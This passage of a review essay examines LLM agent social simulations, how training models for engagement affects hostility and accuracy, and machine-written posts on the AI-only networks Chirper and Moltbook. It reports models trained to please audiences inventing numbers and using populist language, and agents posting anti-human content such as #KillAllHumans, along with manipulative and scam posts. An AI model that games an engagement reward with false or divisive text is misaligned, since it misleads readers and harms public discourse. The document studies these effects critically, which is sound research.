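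Tomašević and colleagues agree that models carry toxic patterns from their training data, and say that this makes their kind of simulation possible. They claim only that the personas and the platform affect where toxicity appears, not that the platform generated it, since the personas prompted it and the uncensored model produced it. This position is reasonable, but their simulation was least accurate about where toxicity appears.

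Larooij and Törnberg warn that their agents are black boxes that may have built-in biases, and call their findings a starting point. They repeated the basic simulation with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and got similar results, so a quirk of GPT-4o mini is unlikely to explain the findings. But the three models could still share biases, because they all learned from large collections of web text that probably overlap.

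In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested the role of the personas using the same simulation software. They kept the platform fixed and removed political statements from the personas. With the full personas, almost no agents followed members of the other party. The researchers then removed the lists of people and groups each agent loved or hated, then its party membership, and finally its past vote. The agents still had their ideology and the issues they cared about, but links between the parties rose towards 21.5 percent, the share an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter.

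The agents were polarized before the simulation began. In a questionnaire given beforehand, agents with full personas overstated the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 15 points on a 100-point scale. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent described Democrats the same way. Removing the same statements only from the public biographies that agents saw when deciding whom to follow had little effect. The division therefore came mainly from each agent's private instructions rather than from how agents appeared to each other.

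Another experiment added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest. These agents never divided as sharply over soccer as over politics, although they used the same platform. The platform's design alone evidently does not turn every disagreement into an echo chamber.

This weakens the claim that platform design is to blame, but does not prove that the training data is, because a platform full of less partisan people would probably be less divided too. The benchmark is also imperfect, since legislators are not ordinary users, and no version of the personas matched all the human data. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records a person's opinions but not how much they care about them, and that the model then treats every opinion as an instruction.

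### A test that could separate the explanations

To separate the effect of the platform from that of the model, a researcher has to vary the platform while keeping the model and personas the same. One group of agents could write without seeing anyone else's posts, a second could use the normal feed, and a third could use a feed ranked differently. If all three groups were equally hostile, the hostility would come from the model and its instructions. If they differed, the platform would matter, at least inside the simulation.

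Some simulations do respond to such changes. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduces an earlier simulation of echo chambers and finds that showing agents opposing views instead of similar ones strongly reduces polarization. So the objection is too strong if it means a platform's design never matters. But Larooij and Törnberg found almost no benefit from showing agents more of their opponents' posts, so similar changes can have different effects in different simulations.

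A response to the platform's design does not fully answer the objection either. The model may have read that people become more extreme when they hear only from those who agree with them, and act that out as well. A stronger test would record the simulation's predictions before running the same experiment on people, using a model whose training ended before the results came out. The quantity to compare is the effect of the change:

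effect = hostility under the new rule − hostility under the old rule

A model that overstates hostility by the same amount under both rules can still correctly predict how much the new rule changes hostility, because the excess cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. If a model is about equally hostile under either rule, it will show an effect close to zero, even if its average hostility is realistic. That prediction would be wrong if people responded to the new rule.

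Such a test also needs several models and several ways of writing the personas. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an echo-chamber simulation with 100 agents and changed one setting at a time. They measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their views, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Change when personas are prose instead of bullet points | Change when the recommended feed is a different size |
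|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.194 | 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek | 0.023 | 0.008 |

For GPT-5.2, rewriting the same persona in a different format had a far larger effect than changing the feed. A researcher who changed both at once could easily attribute the effect of the format to the platform. Neither change made much difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

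Downes and colleagues noted that persona format can also change how often agents cooperate in a game, and Ye and colleagues found that interaction can magnify this effect. For GPT-5.2, the effect averaged 27 percentage points against opponents that followed fixed rules, but reached 75 points when two copies of the model played each other. For DeepSeek, interaction reduced the effect. Testing the prompts on a single agent therefore does not show how much they will affect a whole forum.

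Tomašević and colleagues plan part of the test needed to address the circularity objection. They propose comparing an uncensored model with ordinary chat models on the same platform, and trying feeds that rank posts by date, popularity or controversy.

### Checking simulations against field experiments

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, November 2026) compares simulated changes to a platform with experiments on real users. The researchers used OASIS, the simulator whose generated discussions failed most of ThreadBench's measures, but gave the agents real posts from X to read. The analysis covers 13,835 agents, all run by GPT-4o mini. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

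In some feeds, the researchers replaced two or four of the 40 posts with posts by reliable news outlets. They compared the effect with that of an earlier field experiment in which people saw more news among their YouTube recommendations. Because the two studies added different amounts of news, the researchers divided the rise in news's share of engagement or viewing by the rise in its share of the feed.

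| Experiment | Rise in news shown | Rise in news engaged with or watched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts replaced | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts replaced | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The ratios for people and agents are all above 1, so the direction agrees. An agent that chose posts at random would score 1, because news would make up the same share of its engagement as of its feed. The useful comparison is therefore how far each ratio exceeds 1, which is 0.36 for people, 0.33 for agents with two posts replaced, and 0.11 for agents with four replaced. The agents with two posts replaced come close to the human result, while those with four show less than a third of the effect.

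Li and colleagues also point out that the human experiment used a different platform and measured watching rather than liking or commenting. They call their comparison initial evidence and recommend making predictions before testing people.

Their largest effect has no human benchmark. Agents engaged with news about seven times as much when the two added news posts were at the top of the feed as when they were in random places. Even in the unmodified feeds, 70 percent of the agents' engagement went to the first three of the 40 posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but language models separately respond to text according to its position in a long prompt, which may account for part of the effect.

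Shirani and Bayati simulated a Facebook experiment on 61 million people that tested whether election-day messages encouraged them to vote. Their simulation had 20,000 agents run by three versions of GPT-4.1. As in the real experiment, messages that mentioned friends worked better than messages that only gave information, and some of the effect spread to those who had not received a message. The sizes of the effects differed from the real ones. The agreement in direction is also weak evidence that the simulation is valid, because the original results were published in 2012 and became famous, so the models had probably been trained on accounts of them.

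Both comparisons cover what users do, such as liking a news post or voting, rather than how they write. A 2025 field experiment cited by Li and colleagues may be a suitable human benchmark for hostility. It re-ranked posts expressing partisan animosity, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. Repeating it with agents would show whether their feelings change in the same direction and by a similar amount. Scoring the agents' comments before and after would show whether their tone changes too.

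## Whether training for engagement makes a model more divisive

In the simulations described so far, a feed could promote hostile posts, but the model that wrote them never changed. Developers can also train the model to win engagement, meaning likes, upvotes, shares, replies and views. If people reward attacks on their opponents, a model trained this way may learn to write such attacks, even if it started out milder than the people it imitates.

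### What people reward

Posts about political opponents are shared unusually often. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other side, such as "Republicans" in a Democrat's post, was associated with about 67 percent more shares. The figure was 14 percent for each negative word and 10 percent for each word that expressed both a moral judgment and a feeling. Positive words were associated with slightly fewer shares.

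This word count doesn't measure hostility directly, because a neutral report that names an opponent also raises it. But Facebook posts had about 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions for each additional word naming an opponent, which suggests that many of the posts were attacks or made readers angry in some other way.

Moral condemnation also predicts engagement outside the United States. Park, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, trained a classifier to recognize it in the titles and thumbnails of about 400,000 YouTube news videos. They estimate that a US video with a 100 percent probability of containing condemnation gets 3.04 times as many comments as one with a zero probability, and a Korean video 1.73 times as many. A rise of ten percentage points in that probability goes with about 12 percent more comments in the US and 6 percent more in Korea.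 The analysis controls for channel and date but not subject. Condemnation was most common in videos about scandals and trials, which might attract comments whatever the title.

Ranking by engagement shows people more angry and divisive posts than they would otherwise see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users, comparing the ten tweets the platform ranked first for each person with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. (By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) People were less keen to see the political tweets chosen by the ranking than the newest political tweets. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection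 of value tensions* (2026) suggests that some users even reply to posts they dislike in order to confront them, and that the feed then shows them more such posts.

On Reddit, however, hostility seems to be a slight disadvantage. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2026) examined 11 million posts in 100 subreddits, controlling for the author's reputation and the time of posting. Toxicity lowered a post's odds of a high score by about 5 percent, while writing that was one standard deviation clearer raised them by about 40 percent. Facebook users do not always reward attacks either. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined 62,118 posts by US politicians, commentators and media outlets, and found that expressions of unity with one's own side drove engagement after these crises.

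The conflict may arise partly because platforms count different reactions. Suppose that 55 people like one post and 45 dislike it, while 40 like another and 5 dislike it. If the platform counts only likes, the more divisive post wins by 55 to 40. If it subtracts dislikes, as Reddit's votes do, the other post wins by 35 to 10. A count of replies would probably favour the divisive post again. Training a model on engagement could therefore make it more or less divisive, depending on which reactions are counted.

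Some online negativity may come from people's wish to stand out rather than from rewards. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues analysed more than 2 billion comments and found that Reddit threads grow more negative as they get longer. Interviewed in *Does vitriol make you feel special?* (Boles, 2026), Jackson attributes this partly to the wish to stand out, since there are more ways to criticize something than to praise it. In an experiment, people encouraged to be unique wrote more negative comments than people encouraged to conform.

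### Three ways for engagement to reach a model

Developers can select popular posts as training text, as Dolma's three-vote rule does in a mild form. They can turn past votes into a reward and train the model to write replies that score well. Or they can make the model compete by having an audience choose between posts and training the model on the winners.

Studies of all three methods mostly compare a trained model with an earlier version or a differently trained copy, rather than with a real community. They can therefore show that a model has become more hostile, but not that it amplifies a community's hostility. Chat models usually start out expressing less anger than the people they imitate, so a moderate increase might bring them closer to those people's level.

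### Training on popular posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether training on popular tweets harms a model. From a million public tweets, they selected those under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total and, for comparison, those over 100 tokens with none. They trained copies of four chat models on about 1.2 million tokens from one set or the other, then retrained every copy to follow instructions.

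The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100. A higher risk score means the model complies with more harmful requests. The personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about how to act in various situations.

| Measure | Before | After long, unpopular tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Risk score | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
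| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The popular tweets did more damage on every measure, but the unpopular ones also raised the psychopathy score by 37.5 points, about half as much as the popular tweets did. Popularity cannot explain that part of the increase. The score also did not rise steadily with the share of popular tweets. It was 29.4 for an equal mixture of the two sets, lower than for unpopular tweets alone.

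The two sets differ in both length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also varied one at a time. Short tweets produced a risk score 28.6 points higher than long ones, while popular tweets produced one only 6.4 points higher than unpopular ones. Most of the loss of safety seems to come from the short texts. Popularity had a larger effect than length on reasoning, with a gap of 16.6 points compared with 10.0. The comparison does not cover personality. Dolma's rules keep long, upvoted comments, so the effect of popularity alone is a better guide to such a filter than the combined effect of length and popularity.

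In another experiment, GPT-4o mini sorted the tweets by content, separating conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait from better material. Llama scored higher on psychopathy after training on the sensational tweets than after training on the better ones (46.1 against 25.8), but it also scored higher on agreeableness (82.0 against 70.6). Its risk score was almost the same in both cases.

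Later assistant training did not fully reverse the damage from short, popular tweets. Even after 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, a gap of 17.4 points in the risk score remained. None of these tests involved writing a post, and a model that chooses callous answers on a questionnaire could still write mild comments. The study gives some reason to worry about popular training text, but it does not show that such text makes a model's writing more divisive.

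### A reward built from upvotes

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained models to write replies that Reddit users would be likely to upvote. They first used 400,000 comments from about 14,000 subreddits to train a small Llama model to predict which comments had succeeded, meaning that they scored at least 40 percent as high as their parent comment. This rule adjusts for the size of the audience, but it can be very easy to satisfy. For example, a reply to a comment with a score of two needed only a score of one, which Reddit gives every new comment. The predictor was right about 71 percent of the time on new comments.

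Its predictions then served as the reward for training six other models. Each model wrote replies, the predictor scored them, and the training made high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The models were trained on ordinary chatbot conversations in the "benign" variant and on Reddit threads in the "toxic" variant, with the same predictor in both.

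The table gives toxicity scores for the models' continuations of sentence openings.

| Model | Before | Toxic variant | Benign variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.041 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.078 | 0.038 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.070 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.057 | 0.039 |

Training on ordinary conversations reduced toxicity in five of the six models and lowered the average from 0.073 to 0.050. Training on Reddit threads increased toxicity in three models and reduced it in the three Pythia models. Rewarding upvotes did not in itself make the models more toxic, which fits the finding that toxic posts do slightly worse on Reddit. The conversations used for training seem to matter more.

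The improvement in the Pythia models may be misleading. Before training on Reddit threads, they scored 20 to 25 percent on a four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing. Afterward, the two smallest had almost identical truthfulness scores, although they had begun nearly six points apart. The training may have damaged them so that they wrote nonsense, which is seldom toxic.

To measure bias, Scott and Roberts compared the probabilities each model assigned to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a sentence. The benign variant moved all six models towards the anti-stereotypical versions, and the toxic variant moved five. Scott and Roberts count this as an improvement, but five of the models already favoured the anti-stereotypical versions before training. If a score of zero means no preference, those models moved further from neutral. The overall scores also hide differences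 between types of bias, and the benign variant did not reduce racial bias.

The benign variant made all six models less truthful, even though it used no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favours popular misconceptions. In their results, truthfulness rose in the three Pythia models trained on Reddit threads, although they write that it fell in every condition.

A more accurate predictor of votes can be a worse reward for training a language model. When the researchers gave the predictor the subreddit's name and the time of posting, it improved by 3 to 4 percent. Falcon 1B had a toxicity score of 0.058 before training. After training on ordinary conversations, its score was 0.041 with the original predictor and 0.100 with the more accurate one. Pythia 1B showed no such increase. The researchers suspect that the more accurate predictor learned when and where comments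 do well instead of what makes a good reply.

Rewards from real engagement can also make a model dull. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, to write Bluesky posts about news articles. They gave past posts one point for a like, four for a reply and nine for a repost, and subtracted the poster's usual score. The model earned a reward when its post resembled a successful one. For each article it wrote eight drafts, and the training judged each draft by

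advantage = (its reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

The drafts varied for about 80 training steps. After 100 steps, all eight drafts were the same headline and link. Identical drafts get identical rewards, so every advantage was zero and the training no longer pushed the model to change.

### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) make the strongest claims about engagement. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B separately for three tasks: selling products, campaigning for office and posting about news. In the news task, the model read an article and wrote a post to get as many likes as possible, with instructions to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters who each chose between two posts. Published examples of the characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from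 *Galaxy Quest*.

One training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the post that most characters prefer, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to produce both. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two posts. Text feedback minimizes

−log p(winning post | article) − Σ log p(character's thoughts | article, both posts)

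where the sum runs over the 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

GPT-4o then checked the models' texts for 1,024 new articles or candidates. It labelled a post as disinformation if the post contained numbers that were not in the article, and separately checked for text that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts. In the campaign speeches, it looked for populist language such as "take back" and "the system is broken."

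| Model | News posts preferred to the untrained model's | Posts with invented numbers | Posts encouraging harm | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% | 26.69% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% | 30.01% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% | 29.87% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% | 23.02% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% | 24.45% |
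| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% | 24.97% |

El and Zou describe the best result in the news task as a 7.5 percent boost in engagement. The characters preferred the trained model's post 57.5 percent of the time, which is 7.5 percentage points above an even split, so the figure is not an increase in likes on a platform.

The paper's summary of the election task pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 12.5 percent increase in populist language, but the first figure is from Llama trained with text feedback and the second is from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. That Qwen model gained only 2.4 points in votes.

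### An increase of 188.6 percent

The most striking figure in the study is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, for Qwen with text feedback. Its rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts:

(4.79 − 1.66) / 1.66 ≈ 1.886

Out of 1,024 posts, this is an increase from about 17 with an invented number to 49. The 12.5 percent increase in populist language is from about 273 speeches to 307. The two percentages are very different, but they represent almost the same number of additional texts, 32 and 34. The 16.3 percent increase in encouragement of harm amounts to fewer than three additional posts.

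Llama became more accurate in the news task. It wrote 57 posts with invented numbers, down from about 80, but still more than the trained Qwen wrote.

The reported standard deviations give little idea of how reliable these changes are, because El and Zou calculated them from three runs of the GPT-4o check. For Qwen with text feedback, the three runs gave rates of invented numbers of 4.79, 4.69 and 4.89 percent. This shows that the check is consistent, but not that training another copy of Qwen would give a similar result. For encouragement of harm, the check itself was inconsistent. One of the three runs on the untrained Qwen gave 1.95 percent, about the same as the highest figure after text feedback.

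A second experiment gives a better idea of how much the results vary. It replaced the characters with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models never saw either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But untrained Qwen invented numbers in 1.66 percent of posts in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second. After training with text feedback, it did so in 4.79 percent of posts in both, so the increase was 188.6 percent with the first audience and 77.4 percent with the second.

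With the second audience, invented numbers and encouragement of harm each fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Populist language rose in all four, as it had with the first audience, and the eight increases ranged from 6 to 25 percent. This is the most consistent finding and the closest to divisiveness. The size of the effect is less certain, because untrained Llama's two rates of populist language, 23.0 and 20.9 percent, differ by more than Llama's increase in the first experiment.

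### From simulated readers to real ones

El and Zou tested one of their trained models on people. Participants chose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and preferred the later version in 56.2 percent of 925 choices. The simulated audience preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9 percent, so it was a good guide to which descriptions people prefer. But people may judge a description of a phone case differently from a political speech or a post about a bombing, and El and Zou did not test those on people.

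The simulated readers could not look up a death toll, while some real readers would know the right number or check it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts and so reduce the problem. But the simulation may understate the rewards for hostility. The second audience had no party membership, and film characters have no obvious side in American politics. Attacks on the other party, which strongly predicted sharing on Facebook and Twitter, would have had little appeal to these readers. The readers also had to like one of the two posts, so they could not ignore both or reply in anger.

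The check for invented numbers, done by GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 posts. Ten of the 20 had no invented numbers, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged one of them. Its real rate of false alarms must be much lower than one in ten, because it flagged only 1.66 percent of posts from untrained Qwen, but ten posts are too few to measure that rate. The check also covers only errors that involve numbers. A death toll changed from 78 to 80, which was one of the trained model's errors, counts, but a false accusation without a number does not.

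A more serious gap is that *Moloch's Bargain* did not train a model on randomly chosen winners for comparison. Xing and colleagues found that even unpopular tweets changed a model's behaviour, so some of the changes the study reports may come from further training of any kind. A random control would show how much comes from training to please the audience. Scott and Roberts also did not include a control with a random reward.

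All the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. A larger model might follow the instruction to stay faithful more reliably, or it might be better at finding what wins over an audience. To settle the question, researchers would need to train several copies of a current model on real people's choices, along with random controls, and score the posts for anger at opponents as well as false claims.

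### Changing the reward

A developer can make hostility costly by including it in the reward:

reward = predicted engagement − λ × hostility score

Suppose a hostile draft has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and a hostility score of 0.5, while a calmer draft has 0.50 and 0.1. The calmer draft scores higher only when the penalty weight λ is above 0.25. *Moloch's Bargain* found gains of only a few points from competition, so even a small penalty might reverse many choices in that setting, though nobody has tested this.

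Penalties can also be too strong. Krishnan and Evans added several to stop their Bluesky model from repeating itself and copying its instructions. The combined penalties outweighed the normal rewards of about 0.1 to 0.8, and the model fell back on copying familiar text, including the instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent. They recommend keeping the total to at most half of a typical reward, but their own reduced maximum of 0.85 still exceeds the highest typical reward.

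A penalty also works only on what the score detects. If the hostility classifier misses sarcasm, the model can replace insults with sarcasm and keep the engagement. A toxicity penalty would not discourage politely worded false numbers, nor would a fact-checker discourage contempt. El and Zou propose running checks like theirs during training but warn that no set of checks can cover every kind of harm. Companies that offer training can also refuse some tasks. OpenAI's service rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election material but accepted the social media task.

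Another approach is to reward what people say they want instead of what they react to. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets shown to each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A model trained on what members of a like-minded forum say they want might therefore remain hostile to outsiders. When the researchers also broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility to opponents fell greatly, and readers weren't shown more from their own side.

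## Machine-written comments on AI-only networks and real platforms

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the model, the prompt and the thread. On live networks, thousands of people make those choices for their own purposes. Some networks admit only AI agents, so researchers don't need a detector to find machine-written posts, but they have to get human posts for comparison from elsewhere. On ordinary platforms, human and machine-written posts are mixed together, and researchers first have to tell them apart.

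### Toxic posts on Chirper

Chirper is a network similar to X whose users are all language-model agents. Most agents start from a written backstory. Each remembers its past posts and chooses its own actions, such as posting, replying or following. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.5, and found that 31 percent of the agents had written at least one toxic post.

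This figure says little about the share of posts that were toxic. The agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If every agent wrote exactly that many and toxic posts occurred at random, a toxic share q of only 0.17 percent would be enough:

1 − (1 − q)²¹⁹ = 0.31

The real share could be quite different, because some agents post far more than others.

Toxic posts showed significantly more anger and disgust than posts in general. Many were about humans, often with the hashtag #KillAllHumans. Overall, posts about humans showed 25.5 percent less joy and 5 percent more anger than the average post, but also 12.5 percent more optimism.

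### Why toxic accounts can be popular when toxic posts are not

Hashemi and Macy added up each post's likes, views and comments and averaged the totals for each agent to measure its engagement. Agents that had ever posted something toxic averaged 0.20 standard deviations more engagement than the rest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen toxic agent would have more engagement than a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 56 percent of the time. Yet 80 percent of the toxic agents drew slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts.

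Both results can be true because the first compares different agents and the second compares posts by the same agent. For example, if toxic agents average 12 points of engagement on their ordinary posts and 11 on their toxic ones, while other agents average 10, the toxic agents are more popular even though their toxic posts average one point less than their ordinary ones.

Agents labelled toxic may be more popular because they post more. If 0.5 percent of every agent's posts were toxic, an agent with 20 posts would have a 10 percent chance of being labelled toxic, and one with 500 posts would have a 92 percent chance. The label would then mostly identify frequent posters, which may well have more followers.

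The other 20 percent of toxic agents drew far more engagement on their toxic posts, and Hashemi and Macy call them potential "super-spreaders." Chance could produce a similar split. Suppose an agent writes ten posts, one of them toxic, and nine get 5 views while one gets 100. If toxicity has no effect on views, the toxic post has a 90 percent chance of falling below the average of the others and a 10 percent chance of landing far above it. Shuffling the toxic labels among each agent's posts would show whether the real split differs from chance.

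Neither result shows amplification, because the study does not compare the amount of toxicity on Chirper with the amount on a human network. It does compare how much toxic users follow each other. On a scale where 0 means no more than expected by chance, Chirper scored 0.064 and two human networks scored 0.125 and 0.150. Unlike the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, these agents were not trained to win engagement, so popularity could affect their tone only through what they remembered or read.

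### Moltbook compared with Reddit

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 with a design copied from Reddit, including topical communities, threaded comments and votes. Its members are AI agents that visit on a schedule and post without anyone approving each message. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) used the word-list program LIWC to compare five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name over Moltbook's first two weeks.

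| Words | Moltbook posts compared with Reddit | Moltbook comments compared with Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 77% lower | 81% lower |
| Swearing | 91% lower | 92% lower |
| Sadness | 71% lower | 22% lower |
| Positive emotion | 31% lower | 19% lower |
| "I," "me" and similar words | 72% lower | 49% lower |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | 26% lower | 32% lower |

The last row shows fewer function words on Moltbook than on Reddit. Ordinary English prose needs these words, so some of the Moltbook text may have been code, cryptocurrency commands or another language, which would lower every count in the table. If that explains the whole drop in function words, scaling up the other counts in proportion gives a rough correction. Anger words in comments would then still be about 72 percent lower than on Reddit, but words of positive emotion would be about a fifth higher.

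The loss of emotional and first-person language was especially noticeable in offmychest, a community for personal confessions. The philosophy and consciousness communities were closer to their Reddit counterparts, perhaps because abstract discussion suits the way chat models write.

A classifier identified which of the five communities a text came from 60 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74 percent on Reddit. A third of the Moltbook agents posted in more than one community, compared with 0.5 percent of Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues kept only agents that posted in a single community, accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80 percent. This counts against the idea that models write in the same register on every forum, although the classifier may have recognized subjects rather than tone.

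In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) compared 485 Moltbook threads with 120 Reddit threads. They also had agents prompted with personas comment on the same Reddit posts.

| Average | Reddit users | Persona-prompted agents | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Detoxify) | 0.108 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Similarity in meaning between comments | 0.225 | 0.458 | 0.321 |
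| Words per comment | 34 | 36 | 68 |

Detoxify scores profanity as toxic, so some of the gap in toxicity reflects the lack of swearing. Length also affects the VADER score. A comment whose word values add up to 1 scores 0.25, and one twice as long that adds up to 2 scores 0.46. The higher sentiment on Moltbook and the lower rate of positive words in the first study can therefore both be true. Negative words also fell more than positive ones, which shifts the balance toward positive sentiment.

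Moltbook's comments were more repetitive than Reddit's but less repetitive than those of the persona-prompted agents, which all ran on one model. Moltbook's variety of models and owners may explain why its comments were less repetitive than the agents'. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 34.1 percent of messages in the site's first three and a half days were exact copies of viral templates.

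### Whether negativity spreads between agents

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. The researchers conclude that replies then neutralize the negativity, since most replies to negative content are neutral. Their figures for all comments suggest a different reading:

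| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |
| Replies to negative content | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |

Replies to negative content are neutral about as often as other comments, but they are negative one and a half times as often and positive much less often, so some negativity carries over. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *MoltNet* that early conflict in a thread made later conflict more likely, although the agents quarrelled less than people do.

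Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after receiving many upvotes, based on the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. That share could be high even if upvotes had no effect, because attention on Moltbook fell in early February, when the share of posts that received any comment dropped from 90 to 32 percent. An agent's most upvoted post would therefore tend to be an early one, with most of its other posts coming later.

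Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), who reported the fall in attention in *Form Without Function*, also found much more harmful content on the site than the Detoxify scores suggest. They labelled 2.5 million posts and comments and classed 3.1 percent as toxic, 17.3 percent as manipulative and 7.2 percent as malicious. Both results can be right, because a measure of rudeness would miss content that is harmful but polite. This includes scams, which they count as malicious, and love-bombing (excessive affection used to influence someone), which they count as manipulative.

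Direct hostility was concentrated in political discussion. Only 0.3 percent of the labelled items were about politics, but 35.6 percent of those were toxic. Ten accounts produced 20.5 percent of all the toxic, manipulative and malicious items. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so other agents' votes did almost nothing to discourage them.

### How far human operators shaped the posts

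Moltbook became famous for agents that founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced six such viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li also cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw in the site let people post as any agent.

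To estimate how many agents acted on their own, Li used the timing of their posts. An agent running on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it will interrupt the pattern. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 percent) and those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8 percent). The rest fell in between.

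The first figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, its coefficient is √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if p is above 0.75. The second figure may be too high, because the site shut down for 44 hours during the study. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during the shutdown, leaving 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. If the calculation includes the shutdown, the agent's coefficient is about 1.4, and it counts as human-influenced.

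Operators also shape agents that post on a schedule, because they write the file that describes the agent's personality. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. An agent told to be contrarian used 32.7 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 10.8 for an agent with default settings. Changing the model instead of the personality gave rates of 13.6 to 20.2. The phrases counted included "but" and "however." Each setting had only one agent, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

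Owners may influence their agents unintentionally. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' accounts on X. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, in emotion and style as well as subject. This held even for agents without a public biography, though their owners could still have written private instructions. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up habits from the tasks their owners give them and the conversations they have together.

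Moltbook's mild average tone probably comes more from the models than from the site's instructions to agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to those instructions. Posting volume changed quickly after some of them, but the flattering tone did not. Operators can evidently create agents that depart from that tone, including very hostile ones.

### Machine text on Reddit

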